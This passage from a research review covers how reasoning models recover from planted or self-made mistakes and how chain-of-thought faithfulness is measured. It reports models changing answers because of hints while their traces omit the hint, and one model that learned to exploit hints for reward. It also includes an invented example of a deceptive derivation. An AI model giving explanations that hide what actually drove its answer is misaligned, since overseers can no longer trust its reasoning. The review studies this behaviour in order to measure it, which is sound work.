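The test is weaker evidence about ordinary beginnings, because its "first step" is a complete solution with a wrong last line. The version with the correct result also gives the model the answer, so the drop overstates the harm. The model's accuracy without help would be a fairer baseline. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the 7B model solved about 51% of AIME 2024 and 38% of AIME 2025 on its own. The questions are not exactly the same, but the lower score of 28.5% in this test suggests that a nearly perfect solution with one wrong number can be worse for this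 model than no solution.

A false result doesn't always have such a strong effect. Zhou and colleagues inserted one at 90 points on MATH-500 where the 1.5B model already had the correct answer. The inserted text described finding an earlier error and presented a wrong answer as the correct one. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, it gave the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. In the test by Liao and colleagues, the same model's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 64.4%. MATH-500 is easier than AIME, and in the test by Zhou and colleagues the correct answer could still appear earlier in the text. Either difference might explain why the model did better there.

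Researchers can also write a mistake specifically for the experiment. Von Recum and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, prompt a second model to act as an "evil mathematician" and write one plausible but wrong step in the style of the trace so far. Because the researchers know where the mistake is, they can test whether the original model corrects it, which they could not do with a prefix from a failed trace.

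All these tests impose a beginning on the model, so they don't measure how often it would begin that way by itself. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured both this frequency and the effect of imposing a beginning. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for instance, one possible opening is "4 ×". A program lists every valid solution, so the researchers know which openings can succeed without relying on the model's own traces.

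They trained a 3B model on these puzzles with reinforcement learning. Without help, it solved a puzzle through a given opening only 1.8% of the time. When the researchers supplied just the first number and operator, the rate rose to 21.2%. In a second model, which others had trained with a different algorithm, the rate rose from 10.4% to 18.8%. Both models could therefore complete some solutions that they rarely started. Even with a workable opening, though, they failed about four times in five.

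Training had narrowed the choice of openings. Between steps 50 and 275 of the first model's training, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Zhou and Li also found that valid solutions became less probable during training, and that the change per token was 16 times as large before the first arithmetic operation as after it. So a bad beginning can persist across many samples because the model keeps producing it, even when the model could complete a solution from a better one.

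### The influence of the first word

Even opening words with no mathematical content can affect the answer. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, forced three small DeepSeek-R1 distilled models to begin their reasoning with particular words. The models tended to check their work and try alternatives after "Okay" or "Alright", but were more likely to go straight through the problem after words such as "Let" or "To". Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME, the choice of opening changed accuracy by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

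The first word probably has this effect because these models learned from a mixture of direct solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and longer traces by DeepSeek-R1, so it signals which kind of text comes next.

Neither style is always better. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, an 8B model began with "First", mishandled a carry and answered 116. When forced to begin with "Okay", it checked the sum by converting to base 10 and got the correct answer, 146. On problems like this, forcing a different opening raised accuracy by up to 60%. But on simple factual questions, the longer style made answers worse. A 1.5B model that began with "The" correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece. When it began with "Okay", it wrote several paragraphs of doubts and settled on Thessaloniki.

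Nguyen and colleagues argue that models learn to make such choices badly when their training examples show a decision without the reason for it. They tested this with problems in which a model calculates a variable by following a chain of definitions. Two chains lead away from the starting point, and only one reaches the target. The training solutions always followed the right chain but did not explain why. During training, two small models became highly confident in their first step, whether it was right or wrong. Merely reordering the definitions in a question could change which chain they chose.

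The researchers then added a line to the training solutions that listed the variables the target depends on and named the right branch. With this line, coverage stayed high after training, and at least one of 32 samples was correct on nearly every problem. The models could follow either chain, so they had lacked a reason to choose one before starting.

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the first word from that of the text that normally follows it. They took the first 200 tokens of a trace, changed only the first token and let the model continue. On GSM8K, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the rest of a 1.5B model's reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. For the three models they tested on GSM8K, no such swap raised or lowered accuracy by much more than 3 points.

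The first word still had a direct influence hundreds of tokens later, but mostly at a few positions. A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the difference in length between traces beginning with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. Nguyen and colleagues found larger changes in accuracy, but they let all the text after the first word vary, and some of their problems were much harder. The first word may therefore affect accuracy mainly through the reasoning the model writes after it.

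## Correcting an error inside the same chain

A reasoning model can't delete a bad step from its prefix, but it can write "wait", point out the mistake and continue from a corrected version. In some experiments this almost always works, and in others it almost never does. Most of the difference comes from which problems the researchers chose, how the mistake got into the trace and what text came before it.

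### Recovery from planted mistakes

The best results for self-correction come from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* Von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning traces from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, disturbed it in one of seven ways, and let the same model continue.

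- Two disturbances were harmless in content: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- Two were noise: random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

Each model continued each disturbed trace eight times, and a problem counted as recovered if at least five continuations were correct. On 600 competition problems, recovery was nearly perfect in most cases. Larger models generally did better, and early disturbances did more damage than late ones. In one example, where the false fact was a rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, a 14B model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the condition in the problem.

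The strongest models also coped with repeated mistakes. On a set of logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% with one wrong step to 99.1% with five, while a 1.5B model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. In another test, a different model took over after the disturbance, and its ability mattered far more than which model had written the prefix. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's traces, but the 1.5B model recovered on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

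These results are limited to problems that all nine models had already solved. Von Recum and colleagues kept only those problems so that they could attribute any wrong answer to the disturbance, but a model that finds a problem easy can work it out again.

Models without reasoning training recover much less often. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then changed a detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the original model continued from the altered text.

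| Model | GSM8K, unchanged | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, unchanged | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Every model recovered on some problems, so models can self-correct to some extent without reasoning training. But on GSM8K, the six models other than DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 61.6 points. QwQ 32B Preview also depended on its own writing style. Its accuracy on GSM8K with an error was only 24.0% when another model had written the first 100 tokens.

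### What "wait" contributes

Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to count sentences that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. These made up 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces. The share rose sharply after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that reached the correct answer.

The paraphrase had the opposite effect. It removed hesitations from the prefix, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of the following sentences. Accuracy fell more consistently after a paraphrase than after any other disturbance, including wrong steps, although the paraphrase was meant to change only the wording.

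The researchers conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but their most direct test only partly supports this. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening at the 10% mark raised recovery by 20.5 points. Adding it after a wrong step raised recovery by less than one point at every position, but most models already recovered from wrong steps without help, so there was little room for improvement.

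Adding the word "Wait" can greatly improve self-correction in models without reasoning training. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%.

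Adding "wait" to the chain did little for reasoning models that had gone wrong by themselves. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 at ten points and continued from each. Inserting "wait", an instruction to try another way, or even the word "turtle" gave about the same success rate as adding nothing. The same text worked much better as a new message from the user. A reasoning model already writes "wait" often, sometimes after it has settled on an answer, so one more probably changes little. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model treats a user's message as an outside instruction, but text inside the trace as more of the same reasoning.

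One method cuts a suspect reasoning trace at a learned position and adds the message "Resolve this concisely." Average accuracy across four reasoning models and six sets of maths problems rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. However, each trace had a fixed token limit, and any trace that ended without an answer counted as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from more traces having finished within the limit, rather than from corrected mistakes.

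Recovery also uses extra tokens. In the tests by von Recum and colleagues, a Wikipedia paragraph made traces more than 200% longer on average. That average includes Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces grew by about 400% even after a correct step, so recovery can't explain all of its extra length. For the eight other models in their length comparison, a wrong step lengthened traces by 9% to 32%.

### Mistakes that survive the checking

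Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic figure in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. An AI judge classified 89% of 484 failed traces as trapped, meaning that later checks and new attempts never fixed the original mistake. The traces came from four open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, working on hard competition problems. In each trace, the judge looked for the earliest "wrong commitment", such as an unjustified assumption that restricts everything after it. In one geometry problem, the model assumes that the corners of a polygon lie on a circle.

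The 484 traces all ended in wrong answers, so they leave out every case in which a model made a mistake, fixed it and succeeded. The 89% is therefore not the share of all mistakes that models fail to correct. The judge was given the correct answer and told to identify exactly one trap in each trace. Two people checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 93%. But in 406 of 4,680 labelled traces, the judge had marked the model as never escaping the trap even though the model gave the right answer. The researchers removed these traces from their training data.

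Their remaining data allow a rough estimate of how often models recover from a wrong commitment. On 200 problems, exactly one of the four models was wrong, so 200 traces ended in a wrong answer. But the judge found a wrong commitment in 313 traces on these problems. If its labels are right, at least 113 of those 313 traces, more than a third, ended in a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether removing the commitment helps. They sampled new continuations from just before the commitment, from a later point where the model was checking its work, and from random points. With the 20B model, 17.5% of continuations from just before the commitment succeeded, compared with 6.7% from a later check and 4.3% from a random point. The order was the same for the 4B and 8B models.

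Part of this gap probably arises because a later check always comes after the commitment, and potential falls on average along traces that fail, as we saw with wrong prefixes. The problems were also hard. More than 80% of the 20B model's continuations failed even with the commitment removed.

### Cutting the mistake out

The restart method by Chen and colleagues uses a separate 4B model to decide where to cut.

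1. This model reads the problem and the trace, divided into numbered segments. It predicts which segment contains the wrong commitment and how likely the trace is to recover without help.
2. If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%, the trace stays as it is.
3. If the chance is between 10% and 60%, a program deletes the trace from that segment onwards and the original model continues with its usual settings.
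4. If the chance is 10% or less, the program makes the same cut but also raises the temperature to 1 or adds a sentence telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

The researchers trained the separate model on 3,661 of the judge's labelled traces. For each trace, they sampled 36 continuations from points after the commitment to estimate the chance of recovery. The method doesn't need the correct answer when used on a new problem.

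Restarting raised average accuracy on five maths and science tests from 48.9% to 50.6% for the 4B model and from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8B model. The 20B model gained 1.5 points, while the 120B model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. The baseline is the average accuracy of four separate traces, not a majority vote among them. Restarting used 20% to 39% more tokens than that baseline, depending on the model. The results suggest that restarts can improve a typical trace from a smaller model, but they don't show that restarts beat majority voting.

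The 120B model may not have gained partly because its mistakes were harder to find. The separate model detected a commitment in 98.9% of the 4B model's test traces but only 55.6% of the 120B model's. Across all sizes, it identified the exact segment in 29.1% of the cases it detected, and its average miss was 9 segments in traces of about 56. A wrong guess can delete good work, which does more harm when most of the trace is sound. For the 4B model, cutting every trace at 25% of its length gave 54.1% on four of the tests, compared with 56.4% for the full method.

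Deleting text can help even when the model has already recognised that an approach failed. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, 2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn traces from ten reasoning models into diagrams of steps and mark the branches that the model had abandoned. They call the share of steps in those branches the failed-step fraction. Among traces for the same question, a higher fraction went with lower accuracy in all ten models, on both maths and science. The fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than the length of the trace or the amount of checking did.

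The researchers then edited wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each trace after a failed branch and either kept the branch, deleted it or replaced it with a short summary. The table gives the accuracy of new continuations.

| Model and branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
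| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch still biases the model after it backtracks. Their test probably exaggerates this, because they edited only traces that ended in wrong answers and so left out those in which a failed attempt helped the model find a better approach. The comparison with summaries is more informative, since both versions keep the same earlier text. In three of the four rows, summarizing the failed branch worked almost as well as deleting it, so a brief record of a failed attempt seems to do much less harm than its full text.

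Some systems build this kind of editing into the model's normal operation. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model learns to write a backtrack command. A program then deletes the failed branch and can leave a short note on why it failed.

### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in correct traces by Gemma-2-9B, a model without reasoning training, and let the model continue from there. The change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The same five kinds of change did 12 to 24 points more damage on BIG-Bench Hard than on the knowledge test.

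The kind of mistake also affects whether a model recovers. On the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while changing the wording did so less than a quarter of the time. This difference might also explain why results on GSM8K conflict sharply. Gemma-2-9B recovered from nearly every change there, while the larger Gemma 2 27B got only 12.1% of problems right in the test by Silver and colleagues. Changing a number inside a step can leave the step's stated result intact, so the model can carry on from the right value. If the change alters a fact that the rest of the solution uses, the model has to go back to the question to notice the error.

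Jia and Mu also found that Gemma-2-9B usually recovered on GSM8K without mentioning the changed step. The answer was right, but the trace contained a false step that the answer didn't depend on, so the trace can be misleading as an explanation even when the model recovers.

The length of the planted text matters too. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began reasoning traces with long unhelpful passages, which were rambling text, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution. The five main models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and averaged more than 70% accuracy without the added text. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

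Most of the models could tell that a passage was irrelevant when asked directly, but this didn't help them recover. With the first 10% of an unrelated trace inserted, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70B model. In 28, it carried on with the unrelated topic, and in 29 it stopped at least once to reconsider but only checked its work within that line of thought. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after wrong solutions and full-length solutions to an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

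Von Recum and colleagues used a much shorter unrelated opening than Yang and colleagues did. Von Recum's models had also already written at least a tenth of a correct trace about the right question, while Yang's had no reasoning of their own to return to.

A model's own mistakes are probably harder to correct than planted ones. A planted mistake is often one the model would be unlikely to write, so it may stand out. A mistake the model made itself was reasonably likely under that model, and the model may well repeat it when checking. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may have made recovery artificially easy.

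After finding a mistake, a model must also correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies a failure to notice errors as the main obstacle for four models without reasoning training, but these models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they knew where the error was. Clearer structure can help models both find and correct errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models corrected more of their wrong solutions when they had written them as separate, numbered thoughts, though the researchers first told them that the solution was wrong.

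The findings about how an error's position affects recovery seem to conflict. Early disturbances did the most damage in the tests by von Recum and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues found that models escaped from early commitments more often than late ones. They escaped 16% to 20% of the time when the commitment came in the first fifth of the trace and 10% to 11% when it came in the last fifth. The difference may come from the reasoning before the error. When a correct trace is disturbed late, the model already has most of a good solution and can use it to recover. When a model makes a late mistake on a hard problem, it may have little useful work to draw on, and it has less room to reconsider before the answer.

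A late mistake that looks like a result can badly mislead a model, even when the earlier steps are correct. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed digits in the results of otherwise correct solutions and gave the solutions back to several models as their "previous thought". The models often adopted the wrong number. The test included only six word problems, but its findings are consistent with the large drops that Liao and colleagues found after changing a final result.

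### Training on failed beginnings

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at recovering from errors on problems it usually solves. If all 16 traces for a question are correct, each reward equals the average, so none of the traces becomes more or less likely. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, addressed this by having the model continue from the beginnings of its own rare failed traces.

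They sampled 128 traces for each of 7,500 maths problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and selected the 2,147 problems that the model solved 121 to 127 times. For each problem, they took one wrong trace and cut it where the potential was closest to 50%. They then trained the model to continue from these prefixes, rewarding it for reaching the correct answer.

Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems from the start gave 40.7%, while training on an equal number of new, harder problems gave 44.0%. To test recovery, the researchers had each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong traces. This lowered the original model's accuracy by 12.0 points and the trained model's by 6.5. The model trained on harder problems lost 16.9 points, so better overall accuracy doesn't by itself bring better recovery.

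The trained model also gained less from a correct start. The first 30% of a correct trace raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original model. This is expected from the arithmetic in the previous section, although Kim and colleagues treat it as a mild side effect. For a question with accuracy p from the start, the expected loss from a wrong trace's prefix was Var(V) / (1 − p), and the same reasoning gives an expected gain of Var(V) / p from a correct one. Both depend on how much the potential V varies between prefixes, so training that makes the outcome depend less on the prefix will reduce both unless p changes a great deal. Here the loss shrank by 46% and the gain by 40%. The rise in overall accuracy is therefore better evidence that the training helped than the smaller loss from wrong prefixes is.

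*Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses a related approach without reinforcement learning. It trains a model on new continuations of its own wrong prefixes and excludes the prefixes from the training loss, so the model learns to recover without also learning to repeat the mistake. Kim and colleagues measured gains only in a single 1.5B model on maths problems, and larger models may not benefit as much.

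## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests have found

Jia and Mu could tell that Gemma-2-9B had silently ignored a false step because they had planted it. In most tests of faithfulness, researchers likewise change something, such as a remark in the question or a sentence in the trace, and check whether the answer and the explanation respond as they should.

### Planting a cue in the question

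The best-known test adds a cue that points to a wrong answer. Take a question from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. In an imaginary country, 30% of people own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all the people own at least four? The right option is 7.2%, which is 24% of 30%, and one of the wrong options is 24%. An invented run of the test could go like this:

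1. The model answers the plain question and chooses 7.2%.
2. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 24%.
3. The model writes: "Anyone with at least four TVs also has at least one, so the 24% already covers everyone we need to count. No further adjustment is necessary, and the answer is 24%."
4. The answer has changed to the one in the cue, so the researchers count the cue as having influenced it.
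5. A classifier, which can be a keyword search or another language model, checks whether the trace acknowledges the professor. It doesn't, so the verdict is "unfaithful".

The derivation starts with a true statement and reads well, but it mistakenly treats a share of TV owners as a share of everyone. A reader who noticed this would probably blame carelessness with percentages, because nothing in the trace shows that the model had the right answer before it saw the professor's opinion.

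*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes a case from AQuA in which Llama-3.1-8B chose option E when asked the plain question. When given a hint, it switched to B and wrote a coherent derivation that never mentioned the hint. The hint happened to be correct, so a model can write this kind of derivation for correct answers as well as wrong ones.

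The test supports only the conclusion that the cue affected the answer and the trace left it out. The written steps may also have influenced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Turpin's study used cues such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the positions of correct answers, on BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the test as being that if the chain of thought were the only route from question to answer, a cue that leaves no trace in the chain should not be able to change the answer.

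Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, the paper used six kinds of hint on questions from GPQA and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rates of acknowledgment a little and then stopped helping. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

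### Twelve open models in 2026

Young repeated the hint test with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 300 questions from MMLU and all of GPQA Diamond. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, a hint naming a wrong option changed the model's answer to that option. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified 69.7% of the traces from these runs as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters but had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

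DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more lenient judge could explain the gap.

In some of the 10,276 cases, the hint may not have caused the change of answer. A model can change its answer between two runs, and Young ran each question only once with each hint. One condition contained no written hint and only reordered the options so that the chosen wrong answer came first. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance produces about that many switches in every condition, it explains only a small share of the 3,232 switches with the most effective hint, a supposedly stolen answer key. But it could explain up to 29% of the 650 switches with the weakest written hint, a claim that the model had given the chosen wrong answer in an earlier conversation. The acknowledgment rate for that hint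 could then be as high as 50% instead of the reported 35.5%.

A reasoning model's trace can disclose more than its short final response. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. Only the trace contained a keyword in 55.4% of cases, both texts did in 32.4%, only the final response did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with keywords in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 final responses.

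A user who reads only the final response would therefore miss most acknowledgments. In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models suppress them, but a short response leaves out most of the trace anyway. The share of traces that mention the hint is also uncertain. Young calls keyword search conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount, since the keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace could easily contain for other reasons.

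Results for the leading closed models are hard to compare with these because their developers often show only a summary of the reasoning. A summary can omit a hint that appears in the full trace.

### What counts as an acknowledgment

Suppose the trace about TVs had ended with "This agrees with the professor." A keyword search would count it as faithful. A stricter judge might not, because the trace presents the professor's view as confirmation rather than as a reason for the answer.

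*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 text patterns classified 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models reviewed the traces that the search had not matched. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every trace on whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. The gap between classifiers was much larger for some hints than for others.

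| Hint | Cases | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the last two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases, compared with the 53.7% expected if each had assigned labels at random at its own overall rate. Only the search and panel found an acknowledgment in 883 of the disagreements, and only Claude did in the other 2. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place to seventh, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

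Young concludes that researchers can't compare rates from studies that used different classifiers, but does not say which classifier is right. Comparing the classifiers with human labels might have helped, and this kind of check can also expose a bad judge. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their judge this way. It matched 80% of the human labels, but only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging a hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. Most traces in the study did not acknowledge the hint, so a judge could match most labels and still be poor at finding the traces that did.

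Even so, the finding that models sometimes don't mention a cue that influenced their answer doesn't depend on which classifier is used. Both the panel method and Claude found no acknowledgment in 1,069 of Young's cases, about 10%. The model may have switched answers by chance in some of these cases, but probably not in all of them. The evidence that such omissions occur is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

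### Editing the chain of thought

Other tests change the trace and keep the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 traces for each question. The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

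- In early answering, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and make the model answer at once. If it already gives its eventual answer, the remaining sentences probably weren't needed.
- In the mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. If the final answer changes, the model was using the trace.
- In the filler test, rows of dots replace the trace, much as in one of the controls by Wei and colleagues.
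- In the paraphrase test, another model rewords the beginning of the trace. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

In the filler test, this model did no better than when it answered without a trace, which is evidence against hidden computation. Rewording the trace made little difference to the model's accuracy, which is evidence against a code in the wording.

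Results from the other two tests varied widely between tasks. In one example, the researchers changed the 24% in the TV question to 20%. The model continued from the altered figure and calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, so it chose the nearest one, 4.67%, which shows that the trace clearly affected its answer. The table shows five of the eight tasks. Each score is roughly the share of edited traces that led to a different answer, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

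| Task | Early answering | Mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The traces on LogiQA changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it.

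The low score on ARC Easy has a simpler cause. The model got 4% of these questions wrong without a trace and 4% wrong with one. Its two answers to a question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so they can differ on at most 8% of questions, however closely the model follows its trace. On AQuA, the model is often wrong both with and without a trace, so its answers can differ on many more questions.

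This also makes it difficult to compare models. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, and they suggested choosing smaller models when faithful reasoning matters. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) tested whether this pattern holds outside Anthropic's models. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, it found that scores of this kind largely track accuracy. A larger model could therefore look less faithful simply because it needs less help from reasoning to answer correctly.

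### Needing the chain is different from describing it honestly

Early answering tests whether the model's answer depends on its trace, not whether the trace is faithful. In the invented TV example, the model might return to 7.2% if the researchers deleted the false derivation. The trace would then pass the test because the answer depended on it, even though it hides the professor's influence. Conversely, on an easy problem, a model might know a sum at once and then write out steps that match how it got there. The trace would fail the test but could still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge.

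Reliance on the trace and faithfulness also seem to occur on different questions. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when their initial belief about the question was strong. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak. So reliance on the trace is a poor measure of faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava make the opposite complaint about hint tests, arguing that a trace that omits a hint may just be incomplete, as any readable explanation is, and not unfaithful. In their main experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the traces that followed a hint did not mention it. They then applied two other tests to these traces. One replaced the trace with dots, and the other trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether its answer changed. For some models, more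 than half of the supposedly unfaithful traces passed.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a trace:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the trace that the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the trace that the model wrote with it. In the TV example, this means deleting the professor's opinion and leaving the false derivation in place. If the model still leans towards 24%, part of the hint's effect comes through the derivation.

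With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tasks. When metadata gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. These results are good evidence that a trace can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. They don't show that the trace gives the real reason for the answer, because a made-up justification that influences the model's answer would also show a large indirect effect. Someone who wants to know why the model chose 24% needs to know about the professor's opinion, which the trace leaves out.

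### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

A critic could object that planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked ordinary factual questions in pairs, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair. They made 4,834 pairs and asked 15 models each question ten times.

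One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". When the researchers reversed the question, it answered "no" again, giving the reason that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In 200 runs of each version, it answered "no" to the original question 99% of the time and to the reversed one 63% of the time. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but the first gives "yes" when applied to the reversed question, so the model did not apply one stated rule to both.

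Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it gets wrong more often is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

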